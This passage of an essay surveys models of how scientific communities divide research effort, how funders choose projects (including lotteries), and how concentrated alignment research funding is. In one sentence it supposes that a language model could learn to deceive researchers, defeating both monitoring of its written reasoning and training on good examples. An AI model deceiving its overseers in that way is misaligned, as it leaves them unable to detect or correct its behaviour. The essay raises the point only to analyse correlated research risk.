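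However, the draft suggests that flexibility helps only up to a point. When scientists could see and move to any patch, mixed groups still did best, but all the groups became much slower. The best mix had discovered 79 per cent of the significance after 300 rounds, compared with nearly all of it when the range was ten. Seeing the whole map, the extractors all gathered around the best discovery and abandoned the other hill.

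Thoma thinks a medium range is the most realistic. If a round lasts a month, scientists who can see only neighbouring patches would not know about work they could be doing themselves within two months. This is a reasonable argument about how far scientists can see, but it is less convincing about how far they can move, because a scientist may read about a distant approach in an afternoon and still need years to learn it.

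Thoma's mixed groups also have an incentive problem. At a range of ten, extractors make more significant discoveries per move than explorers, so a scientist who wants to make important discoveries would rather be an extractor. Thoma suggests that the extra prestige and funding for novel work may offset this disadvantage of exploring. That could work even if the novelty doesn't make the findings more important.

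### When the parts of an approach depend on each other

All these simulations use two smooth hills, so a scientist who keeps climbing will reach a peak. In a real field, an instrument may be useful only with a particular method of analysis, and improving one part of an approach may spoil another. Alexander and colleagues therefore turned to NK landscapes, which Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin introduced in 1987 to study how genes work together.

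On an NK landscape, an approach is a string of N components, each either 0 or 1. Alexander and colleagues treat the components as propositions that a scientist accepts or rejects, but they could also be choices of tools or methods. K is the number of other components that affect each component's contribution to the approach's overall score. If K is 0, each component can be improved separately and the landscape has a single peak. As K increases, the landscape becomes more rugged, with more peaks where a scientist can get stuck. When every component depends on all the others, knowing one approach's score doesn't help predict the scores of similar ones.

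The smallest possible example has two components that depend on each other, so N is 2 and K is 1. Suppose the four combinations have these invented scores:

| | Old analysis | New analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Old instrument | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| New instrument | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A researcher who uses the old instrument and the old analysis is stuck at a score of 0.6, because changing only one of them would lower her score, although changing both would raise it to 0.8. Her colleague, who has the old instrument and the new analysis, goes from 0.4 to 0.8 by buying the new instrument. If the first researcher also buys it but keeps the old analysis, her score falls to 0.3.

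The scientists in Alexander and colleagues' simulation copied each other in this piecemeal way. Whenever a change helped one scientist, everybody else made it too. When the scores were assigned at random, copying changed the average final score by at most 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every combination of N and K. The harm in the example is possible but barely shows in these averages, and most of the small differences favoured copying. When matching neighbouring components instead raised the score, copying clearly helped. With 96 components and K at 8, scientists who copied reached a slightly higher score in about a quarter of the steps.

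Alexander and colleagues conclude that learning from others is useful only on some landscapes, and that Weisberg and Muldoon built one of these into their model. But Alexander and colleagues' result also depends on how people copy. If the researcher in the example had adopted her colleague's whole approach, including the new analysis, her score would have risen to 0.8.

### Copying a better approach instead of the best one

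*Better than Best* (Wu 2023) uses NK landscapes on which researchers copy whole approaches. Each approach has 20 components, so there are more than a million to choose from. Each community has 100 researchers, linked at random, who know their contacts' approaches and scores. In most rounds, a researcher changes one component of her approach and keeps the change if it improves her score. At regular intervals, she copies a contact instead. In one community, each researcher copies the contact with the best score, while in the other, she copies a random contact whose score is better than hers.

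The community that copies the best approach is ahead at first and agrees sooner, but the one that chooses at random among the better approaches ends up with a higher score. Suppose a group knows of two promising approaches, which score 0.6 and 0.7. Small improvements could raise the first to 0.9 but the second only to 0.75. If everybody copies the best, they all move to the second approach and get stuck at 0.75. If they choose at random among the better ones, some will work on the first and may discover the route to 0.9, which the rest can then copy.

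Finding an improvement takes time, so if researchers copy each other every round, those working on the first approach may switch to the second before they find the improvement. Wu found that copying a better approach always beat copying the best one when researchers copied less often than every round, but not always when they copied every round.

The benefit comes from the same temporary variety that Zollman found in sparse networks, but researchers don't have to hide their results from each other. Communities with more links ended up with much lower scores when everybody copied the best approach, but extra links did little harm when everybody copied one that was better than their own. Researchers also never have to switch to a worse approach, so this policy is easier to ask of them than working on something they think is inferior.

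Researchers who copy a better approach instead of the best one give up some immediate gain, though, which tempts them to free-ride. In communities where some researchers copied the best approach and others copied a better one, everybody eventually reached the same solution, but those who copied the best scored higher along the way. These mixed communities did better than those where everybody copied the best, and worse than those where nobody did. So Wu's result supports having researchers work on different approaches, but not having them use different rules to choose one.

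The researchers in Wu's model can also replace every part of their approach in a single round, without penalty, however different the new one is. In a field where people need years to retrain, fewer of them would switch. That could preserve variety without any special rule, but it would also delay the spread of a good approach.

### When it pays to have a few individualists

Pöyhönen argues that the approaches on an epistemic landscape complement each other, so exploring it should not be treated as a search for the solution to one problem. The highest point is only the most productive place to work at the moment. A community whose members all rush there looks successful if judged by how quickly it found the peak, but its members no longer divide their labour.

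He therefore makes approaches wear out. Every step that a scientist spends on a patch extracts part of its remaining significance and leaves less for the next visitor. Scientists can see everyone's results, as they might at a conference, but they have to walk to a distant approach one step at a time. A scientist who finds that her results are no longer holding up considers joining a colleague. She does so if

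(gain in significance) / (time needed to get there) > α

where α is her personal threshold. Otherwise she looks for higher ground nearby. With α at 100, a scientist on flat ground will join a colleague at a peak 1,000 units high only if it is less than ten steps away. With α at 1, she will cross the whole map. Pöyhönen calls these two types individual learners and social learners.

He simulated 50 scientists on a landscape with two smooth hills and on a rugged version of it with 200 small bumps, each of which can trap a climber. The figures below are the share of total significance each community had extracted after 400 steps.

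| Landscape | Individual learners | Social learners | Varied thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Rugged | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

How the scientists learn makes almost no difference on the smooth landscape. On the rugged one, individual learners get stuck on local peaks. Social learners extract twice as much as individual learners there, because they will cross low ground to reach a colleague who has found something good.

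But social learners tend to gather on one hill. After they have used it up, at around 500 steps, they often fail to find the other hill. A community with 80 per cent social learners and 20 per cent individual learners did better in the long run, because one of the individual learners had usually stayed on the other hill and could lead the rest there. Pöyhönen found that communities did best with 10 to 20 per cent individual learners. With more, too many scientists were stuck on bumps. On extremely rugged landscapes, none of the communities made much progress.

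The exact share of individualists should not be taken as advice, because even the ranking of the uniform communities depends on how quickly scientists exhaust an approach. The results in the table assume that a scientist extracts 1 per cent of a patch's remaining significance per step. When Pöyhönen raised this to 10 per cent, individual learners on the rugged landscape did better than social learners (0.41 against 0.34), because a few scientists who happened to find the hills could exhaust them on their own.

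Pöyhönen's results also conflict with those of Thoma, who found that mixed groups did much better on smooth hills. Scientists in Thoma's model can jump from one approach to another and lose nothing by leaving an approach after one round, whereas those in Pöyhönen's must move step by step across the ground in between, and their approaches take time to exploit. Pöyhönen suggests treating such models as a family and trusting only the results that hold when these background assumptions change.

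### How rugged is a real field?

Applying these models requires knowing the shape of a field's landscape, and the definition of K suggests one way to find it. Weisberg and Muldoon mention research on HIV treatment, where approaches differ in their drugs, treatment cycles and methods of assessment. If a new treatment cycle improves results with every drug, the choice of cycle and the choice of drug are largely independent, and laboratories can safely copy the new cycle. If it helps with one drug but makes another less effective, the landscape is rugged in that direction. Researchers could test this by changing the components separately and together, then checking whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate ones.

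Another sign is how much results differ between similar approaches, since on a smooth landscape a small change in method leads to a small change in what one learns. Comparing groups that started from different approaches and spent years refining them would also help. The landscape probably has few peaks if the groups end up working in much the same way, and many if they end up with different approaches of very unequal quality and no small change helps the weaker groups. Someone using Thoma's or Pöyhönen's model would also need to know how long it takes to change approaches and how quickly an approach stops producing new results.

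All these tests are harder than they sound because they require a measure of significance that the whole field accepts. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity?* points out that the existing models assume scientists with the same evidence always agree on what an approach is worth. De Langhe and Greiff's clusters of researchers, who disagree about which problems matter, would each draw a different map. The published record is also a biased sample, because laboratories publish few of their failures. A map based on journals would therefore omit many dead ends and probably look too smooth.

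Pöyhönen wrote in 2016 that data on the difficulty of scientific problems, on how scientists learn, and on how the parts of an approach depend on each other were not readily available, and that it was often unclear how to obtain them. Alexander and colleagues go further and suspect that the shape of a real landscape may be unknowable. This seems right for a whole landscape, since most of it consists of approaches nobody has tried. But it is too pessimistic about the area around current work, where researchers can at least test whether particular components interact.

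*The Diversity Gap*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, reports that quantitative studies of real groups sometimes find that diversity improves what a group learns, but often find no effect or a negative one. Pöyhönen's model would predict such mixed results if the groups had worked on problems that differed in ruggedness. To test that explanation, researchers would have to measure how rugged each problem was before seeing which groups did well.

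## When a funder chooses the split

In all these models, researchers choose their own approaches. They may want a prize, follow their beliefs or copy a colleague, but none has to apply for funding first. Avin, in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, calls this a "pernicious" assumption, because there are always more researchers and projects than funders can support. A scientist decides what to propose, but if the funding agency turns her down, her choice has no effect on how the field divides its labour.

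### The republic and the monarch

Kitcher's philosopher-monarch knows how likely each approach is to succeed at every level of staffing. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought nobody knows enough to direct science from the centre. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compared scientists to people assembling a large jigsaw puzzle. They finish fastest if they work in sight of each other, so that when one fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. If they all waited for one organiser's instructions, they would be hardly faster than the organiser working alone. Kaaronen's *Exploration and Exploitation in Scientific Inquiry* (2018) uses Polanyi's picture of self-organising science to explain why scientific freedom still matters.

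A jigsaw is easier than the problems Kitcher and Zollman describe. Anyone can see whether a piece fits, but a good treatment can look bad for a while. A helper who finds one corner crowded can also start on another by herself, while a chemist who is the only one to leave a crowded method may achieve almost nothing.

Polanyi wanted scientists to decide who gets funding by judging each other's proposals on scientific value, plausibility and originality. The last two conflict, because the more original a project is, the harder it is to tell whether it is plausible. According to Avin, Polanyi accepted that peer review would sometimes reject a good original project, because it would also keep out "cranks and dabblers". The philosopher Donald Gillies argues that science loses more when it misses a rare, highly original success than when it occasionally funds an implausible project that leads nowhere,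 so he would choose projects at random.

So Polanyi's republic has gatekeepers too. A real funder has some of the monarch's power but only the knowledge that reviewers can supply.

### What a funder can do that researchers can't

A funder can free a field that is stuck on one approach by paying for enough research posts at once to take another approach past its critical mass. It can also pay for exploration that every researcher would like someone else to do.

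Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, use simulations to challenge the view that science works best when institutions leave scientists alone. Their scientists choose between a safe line of research, with the best average results so far, and a risky one whose value nobody knows well. They usually take the safe line but try the risky one with some small probability. If the risky line is better, scientists who each follow the evidence neglect it, and the community does worse than it could.

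Scientists could correct this by exploring more often, but they have little reason to, because the one who tries the risky line gives up other work while everyone who reads her results benefits. Suppose, using invented figures, that a trial of the risky line takes 10 units of other work from a researcher, and the result is worth 2 units to each person who sees it. In a group of eight who share everything, the trial is worth 16 units, so the group should want it, but the researcher who runs it gets back only 2. A grant worth a little more than 8 units to her would make the trial worthwhile for her.

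In a ring, where only her two neighbours would see the result, the trial would be worth 6 units in total and nobody should run it. Sharing results therefore makes exploration more valuable but also more tempting to leave to others. This may help explain why, in the same simulations, a fully connected group did better than a ring only if its members explored often.

Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that actively encouraging unpopular, risky science would improve results in some situations. For this to work, neglected approaches must turn out better than they look often enough to justify the effort spent testing those that don't.

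Researchers may become cautious even if nobody weighs the risks. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) considers two reasons why cautious laboratories might multiply when laboratories pass their practices on to their students. Risky work fails more often, so fewer of the people who do it go on to train successful students. Even a successful risky project may be hard to pass on, while a cautious laboratory can give its students work that continues to succeed. If this is right, urging scientists to be bolder would not be enough, and a funder would also have to support risky laboratories long enough for them to train successors.

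### One judgement in place of many

The argument against letting a funder choose the split is that it replaces many judgements with one. Scientists who choose for themselves make separate mistakes, some of which cancel out, while a funder's mistake shifts the work of everyone who depends on its money.

Suppose only one of two approaches can work, and an expert who studies them has a 70 per cent chance of favouring the right one. If a single funder gives all its money to the approach its expert prefers, the right approach gets nothing 30 per cent of the time. If three funders each have a third of the money and consult separate experts, whose errors are independent, all three back the wrong approach less than 3 per cent of the time. But if they all consult the same expert, they all back the wrong approach 30 per cent of the time. Several funders help only if they disagree, and if a third of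 the money is enough to test an approach fairly.

A single funder can avoid the danger by dividing its money even though it has a favourite, as Kitcher's monarch would. In the chemists' example, a planner who divides the field loses little even if they mix up the two methods. Most of the harm comes from committing everything to the approach that looks best, as a committee tends to do if it ranks proposals and funds them from the top.

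### Ranking proposals or drawing lots

Avin tests this by adding a funding agency to the epistemic landscape, where each tile now stands for a possible project. There is one hill for every 100 tiles and one scientist for every 200, so a map of 100 by 100 tiles has 100 hills and 50 scientists. A grant lasts between two and seven years. When it ends, the scientist adds her project's significance to the field's total and applies to work on the highest neighbouring tile. Newcomers apply to work on random tiles. About one application in five succeeds. The simulation covers 50 years.

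He compares five ways of choosing among the applicants.

| Funding rule | Who gets the money |
|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | Those whose projects really are the most significant |
| Expert ranking | Those with the most significant projects among the ones similar to past or present work |
| Lottery | Applicants drawn at random |
| Established scientists only | Those who already had funding at the start |
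| Triage | Half by expert ranking among familiar projects, half by lottery among unfamiliar ones |

No agency could use perfect foresight, but it serves as a benchmark. Expert ranking is a generous model of peer review, because the experts know the exact value of every project similar to one already tried. They know nothing about other projects and reject them all.

The landscape also changes as scientists work on it. A project loses all its significance once it is finished. In most of the experiments, a major discovery makes similar projects less novel and creates a new hill elsewhere.

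On large landscapes, the lottery produced significantly more than expert ranking because the experts knew so little of the map. Experts can judge projects up to two tiles from any that a scientist has started, so each started project lets them judge 21 tiles, including its own. With one scientist for every 200 tiles, they can judge only about a tenth of the map at the start. A newcomer with an idea from a random part of the map therefore has about a 90 per cent chance of rejection, however good the idea is. The lottery funds many poor projects, but it also funds some good ones that the experts could not have judged.

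Avin attributes this to the community having more landscape to explore relative to its size. That can't fully explain his results, because he added scientists and hills in proportion to the size of the map.

The result depends on how far the experts can see. On a map of 150 by 150 tiles, the lottery beat expert ranking when the experts could see two or three tiles, and triage still led when they could see four or five. With perfect foresight, choosing on merit was best.

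Avin argues that two tiles is realistic by citing a study in which Kevin Boudreau and colleagues compared the novelty of research proposals with reviewers' scores. Scores were highest when about half of a proposal's key terms were new to the literature, and they dropped steeply when more than 70 per cent were. He infers that projects one tile apart share 50 to 70 per cent of their content, and that reviewers would never fund a project three tiles from past work. He puts the overlap at three tiles at 6 to 25 per cent, but multiplying the same shares gives 13 to 34 per cent, so reviewers might fund a few such projects. This doesn't overturn his conclusion, because the lottery also did better when the experts could see three tiles.

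A funder might still prefer expert ranking because each grant is less likely to disappoint. The simulations support this only when finished projects lost their significance and nothing else on the map changed. When discoveries also affected the rest of the map, ranking was no longer better at guaranteeing a minimum quality.

The model leaves out some reasons to use peer review. Its scientists are equally able and always finish their projects, so reviewers have no incompetent applicants to reject. The pool of applicants also stays the same under every funding rule, whereas people might write more applications, or worse ones, if they knew that grants were awarded by chance. Each figure for the total significance discovered is an average of only five runs.

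In a later policy paper, *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, Avin (2018) acknowledges that such models are "fairly abstract". He proposes a milder scheme than a pure lottery. As Bedessem (2019) summarises it in *The division of cognitive labor: two missing dimensions of the debate*, reviewers would first pick out the best and worst proposals, and only the rest would enter a draw. Lotteries would be wrong where a problem needs a quick answer or where scientists have already explored the area well.

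Another alternative is baseline funding, which gives every scientist a small, stable sum. *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding* (Sakamoto 2023) extends the landscape model to compare it with a lottery. Baseline funding may favour long-term work because nobody's money runs out, but each scientist gets less than a lottery winner would, which is a serious drawback for an approach that needs expensive equipment.

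### Evidence from real funding rules

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a partial lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013. Reviewers check that each proposal is eligible and potentially transformative, and the council picks at random among those that pass. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Mengyao Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 63 per cent accepted a lottery for these grants and 25 per cent opposed it. For other kinds of grant, 40 per cent were in favour and 37 per cent against. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their application, which slightly eases the worry that lotteries encourage careless proposals. Only 39 per cent of those invited replied, and winners were more likely to reply and to support the lottery.

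A survey of opinions can't show whether lotteries lead to better discoveries. To test that, a funder could randomly assign similar proposals to a panel or a lottery and compare the results years later. The comparison would need to cover the whole set of projects, because the lottery does better in the simulations thanks to a few successes in unfamiliar areas.

The evidence is stronger on the terms under which scientists receive money. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) chooses people instead of projects, supports them for at least five years and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds specified projects, with shorter grants and less tolerance for early failure. The study followed 73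 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards.

After adjusting for earlier differences between the groups, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent, and of papers among the most cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. HHMI scientists also produced more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything they had published before, and moved further from their previous topics, as one would expect if they were exploring more.

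HHMI selects people it expects to do well, though, and it may see promise that their records don't show. Its scientists also had generous funding, which could account for part of the difference. The study is good evidence that patient funding and exploration go together among excellent scientists. It is much weaker evidence on how a funder should divide money between rival approaches, since HHMI leaves that choice to the scientists. Avin notes that his results don't extend to funders that back people instead of projects.

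### How a sponsor can bias a field without corrupting anyone

A funder in these simulations wants significant discoveries, but many sponsors want a particular answer. Holman and Bruner modelled two ways such a sponsor could mislead a field.

Their first model, from 2015, adds a biased agent to Zollman's community who always works on the sponsor's preferred option, reports results that make that option look better than it is, and never changes its mind. Well-connected communities cope better than sparse ones because their members see more honest results to set against the biased ones. Members can also learn to give less weight to a colleague whose results look suspicious. Both defences depend on someone producing distorted results that others can recognise.

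The second model in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) starts with a community of 20 researchers who compare a drug with no treatment. The drug is worse, with a success rate of 0.45 against 0.50 for no treatment. But researchers measure success in different ways, so each has her own pair of rates, drawn at random around the true ones. Each can also run a different number of trials per round, from 50 to 100. A sponsor pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look better than a certain threshold, but nobody changes their views or behaviour for the money.

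Suppose the measured rates have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the sponsor funds any method that puts the drug's success rate above 0.48. About 27 per cent of methods will pass, and they will give the drug an average success rate of 0.51, while their measurements of no treatment are still correct on average. The sponsor has then found a group of honest researchers whose combined results make the drug look better than no treatment, although it is worse.

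If each of the 20 researchers can run 75 trials and five of them qualify, those five produce a quarter of the field's data. When the sponsor pays for each of the five to run another 100 trials, their share rises to 44 per cent. Their colleagues learn from all the published data, so the drug now looks better to everyone.

The sponsor's money also affects who teaches the next generation. In each round there is a 2 per cent chance that a newcomer replaces one researcher. The newcomer learns her methods from an existing researcher, and the more trials a researcher runs, the more likely she is to be the teacher. In the example, this gives the following chances.

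| Researchers using methods the sponsor likes | Chance that a newcomer learns one, without the sponsor | Chance with the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 44% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 70% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 88% |

Without the sponsor, these methods are as likely to lose a user when someone leaves as to gain one when someone arrives. The sponsor's funding tends to make them spread, and every newcomer who learns one also qualifies for funding. Holman and Bruner found that even modest funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and that more funding reduced the likelihood further.

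The sponsor can do this only if researchers use different methods, because it would have nobody to select if they all measured success in the same way. Varied methods also made the community less accurate without any sponsor, because a method that favoured the drug could spread by chance. Zollman's researchers, by contrast, benefit from variety in the treatments they test.

Adding an independent funder can make the problem worse. Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their model that supports anyone who runs at least 75 trials a round. Half the researchers would reach this level by themselves, but 90 per cent of those the sponsor funds would reach it with the 20 extra trials it provides, so the agency ends up favouring researchers the sponsor already funds. The community became less reliable under this policy, but much more reliable when the agency ignored industry-funded trials in deciding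 whom to support.

The case behind the model is about drugs for irregular heartbeats. Doctors believed that suppressing the irregular beats would prevent heart attacks. In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown warned that the drugs could endanger patients, and his colleagues tested the drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded these researchers. Morganroth chaired an industry-sponsored conference on how regulators should judge the drugs, and suppression became the usual measure even among researchers without industry money. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts.

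A large randomised trial reported in 1989 that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people. Holman and Bruner point out that Morganroth had held the same views before he worked with industry, and that several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial.

We can't separate the effect of selection in this history from that of ordinary conflicts of interest, which were also present, but the model shows that selection alone would have been enough. Selection does not require commercial motives. A charity or government agency that sincerely prefers one method would affect a field in the same way, and so would a major funder of alignment research with firm views on what counts as progress.

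### After a leader dies

Researchers who gain influence in this way may also discourage people with other ideas. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happens to a field when such a person dies. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active, and compared their narrow fields with similar ones whose stars were still alive.

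After a star's death, former collaborators published much less in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many of these scientists came from outside the field and were not established rivals.

The stars had seldom used direct control of journals or grants to exclude outsiders. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a living leader. Even after the star's death, they were slower to enter if the star's collaborators held influential positions or formed a close-knit group. So a field may be harder to enter than one would expect from its formal rules, and a funder that relies on the field's leading figures for advice could make entry harder still. Stars may also have built the fields that outsiders later found worth entering,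 so the study does not show that they are bad for science in general.

### Choosing how to keep variety

Funders are only one possible source of the transient diversity that Zollman's communities need. Limiting communication is another, but it wastes data and is impractical. Scientists want to share their results, and an agency could stop them only by crude means such as cutting conferences or slowing journals. Temporary isolation is easier to defend when it serves as a check. The Event Horizon Telescope project had four teams produce images of a black hole separately before comparing them, so that one team's mistake could not spread to the others.

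Individual stubbornness can also preserve variety. Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor found in a 2021 model that mild confirmation bias, the tendency to attend to evidence that fits one's beliefs, can do the same. But nobody knows how to give scientists the right amount of either, and in the models too much leaves a community permanently divided. Stubborn dissenters can also weaken public trust in well-supported findings.

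In Wu's model, a dominant group prolongs exploration by ignoring a marginalised one, but no benefit to inquiry could justify treating people unfairly to get it. The better response is to make the marginalised group's work more widely known, so that the rest of the community can learn from it. In another model, Wu found that companies benefit when they keep their own results secret but read everyone else's. The variety of approaches then helps only the companies that withhold their results. A rule requiring companies to publish after a delay would spread the benefit while leaving them some reason to do the research.

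Coordination by funders has fewer of these drawbacks, because nobody has to be ignorant, irrational or badly treated. In the bandit problem, a single gambler does well by mostly playing the machine that looks best and sometimes trying the others, less often as he learns more. A funder can copy this by giving most of its money to the leading approach and a smaller amount to its rivals. Individual scientists don't have to switch back and forth, which would be costly where equipment and training are specialised. Long grants can protect a few laboratories that work permanently on the less promising approaches.

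Someone who accepts such a grant takes a risk for the benefit of others, since she is less likely to make a discovery and get credit for it. It seems fair to compensate her, and she might not accept otherwise. When experts disagree about which approaches are promising, a funder could use a weighted lottery that gives better-rated projects a higher chance of funding and the others some chance. Funders are more limited in medicine, because doctors should not give patients a treatment they believe is inferior just to keep a line of research going. A funder can still support doctors who sincerely disagree about which treatment is better.

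This kind of coordination is easiest where one or two agencies pay for most of the work. Where there are many funders, each would have to know what the others support and be willing to fill the gaps. In the United States, businesses fund 72 per cent of research and development, and public agencies have little control over how they spend that money. How much variety a funder should support also depends on the problem. It should support less if a decision is urgent or a few tests can settle the matter, and more if working on an inferior approach might lead to a better one, as on a rugged landscape.

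### Dividing what, exactly?

Bedessem doubts that funders can take much advice from these models, because it is unclear what the models divide effort among. Kitcher writes about methods, Strevens about research programmes and others about theories or projects, as if the choice made no difference. But research aims are nested. Someone looking for a treatment for a bacterial disease can try to develop a vaccine or an antibiotic. There are several ways to make a vaccine, and each relies on techniques that have their own problems.

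In his example, the vaccine looks less promising than the antibiotic only because scientists can't yet extract a certain protein efficiently. A funder comparing the two would favour the antibiotic. But if it compared the antibiotic with work on the extraction technique, it might favour the technique, which would help with several vaccines and in other fields. The best split therefore depends on how the funder divides the research into rival approaches.

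He makes a similar point against Kummerfeld and Zollman. Scientists who crowd into a safe project may make poor progress on the problem it was meant to solve but produce techniques that are valuable elsewhere, so the crowding might be useful for science as a whole.

Some approaches also complement each other rather than compete. Genetic, neurological and social studies of human behaviour may each explain part of it, and a full explanation may need all three. A funder who asks which of them is most likely to succeed has therefore misunderstood the problem. In Kitcher's example, by contrast, one method is enough to find the structure of the molecule.

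These are good reasons to look closely at a field before using a model of it. But a funder still has to divide the money, and Kitcher's calculation is harder but still relevant. If an extraction technique helps two approaches, the funder can count it as a separate investment and credit it for helping both.

Bedessem is less convincing about lotteries. He argues that funders know more about unfamiliar projects than Avin assumes, because parts of those projects are often useful in other areas. If so, better evaluation would reduce or even remove the need for chance. He suggests letting all active scientists choose a limited number of their colleagues' proposals and funding the proposals chosen most often. This would draw on more knowledge than a small panel has. But an idea that only a few people understand would still do badly in a general vote. And if many scientists share the dislike of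 novelty that Boudreau and colleagues measured, asking more of them would not remove that bias.

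## What monoculture means and how far alignment research shows it

A field is a monoculture if most of its effort goes to approaches that would fail for the same reason. Nobody can observe this directly while the problem is unsolved, because the approaches have not yet succeeded or failed. People who worry about monoculture in alignment research therefore point to observable features, such as one foundation funding much of the work or many researchers choosing the same topic. But these features are neither necessary nor sufficient for a monoculture.

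### Four kinds of narrowness

Monoculture can mean that a field has few funders, or few popular agendas, as alignment researchers call their approaches. It can also mean that researchers share methods, such as running experiments on the same handful of language models. Or they may share assumptions, so that agendas that look different all depend on the same claim being true.

The number of funders doesn't determine how varied a field's research is, because a single rich foundation could support many groups that disagree, while dozens of foundations could all choose the same three. Agendas with different methods can also share an assumption. For example, monitoring a model's written reasoning and training it on examples of good behaviour may both fail if the model has learned to deceive the researchers.

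Shared methods and assumptions make approaches fail together. In the 1950s, every laboratory that looked for stomach bacteria with Palmer's unsuitable stain would have missed the cause of ulcers, however many had tried. Having few funders or few popular agendas is less direct evidence of monoculture, but it makes shared mistakes more likely and limits how many ideas researchers try.

### Measuring concentration

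Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares. The same index works for the shares of researchers or money that go to different agendas:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k²

H is 1 if one agenda has everything and 1/k if k agendas have equal shares. Its inverse, 1/H, is called the effective number of agendas. It equals the actual number when the shares are equal and is smaller when they are unequal.

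Suppose four agendas have 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent of a field's researchers. H is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42, and the effective number is about 2.4, so the field is as concentrated as one with slightly more than two equal agendas. Very small agendas hardly affect the result. If one of the 10 per cent agendas split into ten of 1 per cent each, a simple count would rise from 4 to 13, but the effective number would still be about 2.4.

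The index uses only shares, so it can't show whether an agenda has a critical mass of researchers. A tenth of a field of 1,000 is 100 people, which may be plenty, but a tenth of a field of 50 is five. The index also depends on how the field's work is divided into agendas. If the two largest agendas in the example are versions of the same idea, the shares become 80, 10 and 10 per cent, and the effective number falls to 1.5.

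### Why counting agendas is not enough

Even a perfect count would not show how the agendas' chances of success are related. If two agendas each have half of the researchers and a 40 per cent chance of success, the effective number is 2, but the chance that at least one succeeds can be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent. That chance is the sum of the two individual chances minus the chance that both succeed.

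| How the two approaches are related | Chance that both succeed | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| They never both succeed | 0 | 0.80 |
| They are independent | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Both need one assumption that is 50% likely | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| They stand or fall together | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Suppose that two approaches share an assumption with a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that each approach has an 80 per cent chance of success if it is true and none if it is false. Each still has a 40 per cent chance overall. If the assumption is true, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.96, so the overall chance is half that, or 0.48. The second approach therefore adds only 8 percentage points to the first. In Kitcher's example of the chemists, where the two methods never both succeed, it would add 40, so his simplification is the most favourable possible for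 dividing a field.

More approaches of the same kind help very little. A third one that needed the same assumption would raise the chance of success from 0.48 to 0.496, and no number of them could raise it above 0.50. An unrelated approach with only a 0.20 chance of success would raise it to 0.58. So an approach that looks half as promising as the others can add about six times as much to the field's chance of success as a third similar one would, if it doesn't depend on their shared assumption.

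The same arithmetic applies when a developer uses several safety techniques at once, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. If three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous behaviour and their misses are independent, 0.1 per cent gets past all three, but if they all miss the same cases, 10 per cent gets through.

### Who pays for alignment research

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more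 than in all of 2025.

Alignment research accounts for only part of the $351 million. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for applicants to the MATS research fellowship, puts the foundation's technical team's 2025 grants at "$150M+". If the true figure is close to that, more than half of the total went to other work.

*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) compares the main philanthropic funders of AI safety. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

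| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided 74 per cent of the money in 2025 and will provide 56 per cent in 2026. The effective number of funders rises from 1.8 to 2.6. Many of the figures are best guesses, though. The forecast for Longview, for example, comes from doubling the growth in its total over the first half of the year. Some money also appears twice because funders give to each other. The figures cover more than alignment, too, since the OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

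Separate funds sometimes share donors. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, got its first money from Moskovitz, the investor Jaan Tallinn and others, and Tallinn also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Funders also often support the same groups. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by a research group, lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the group's principal supporters.

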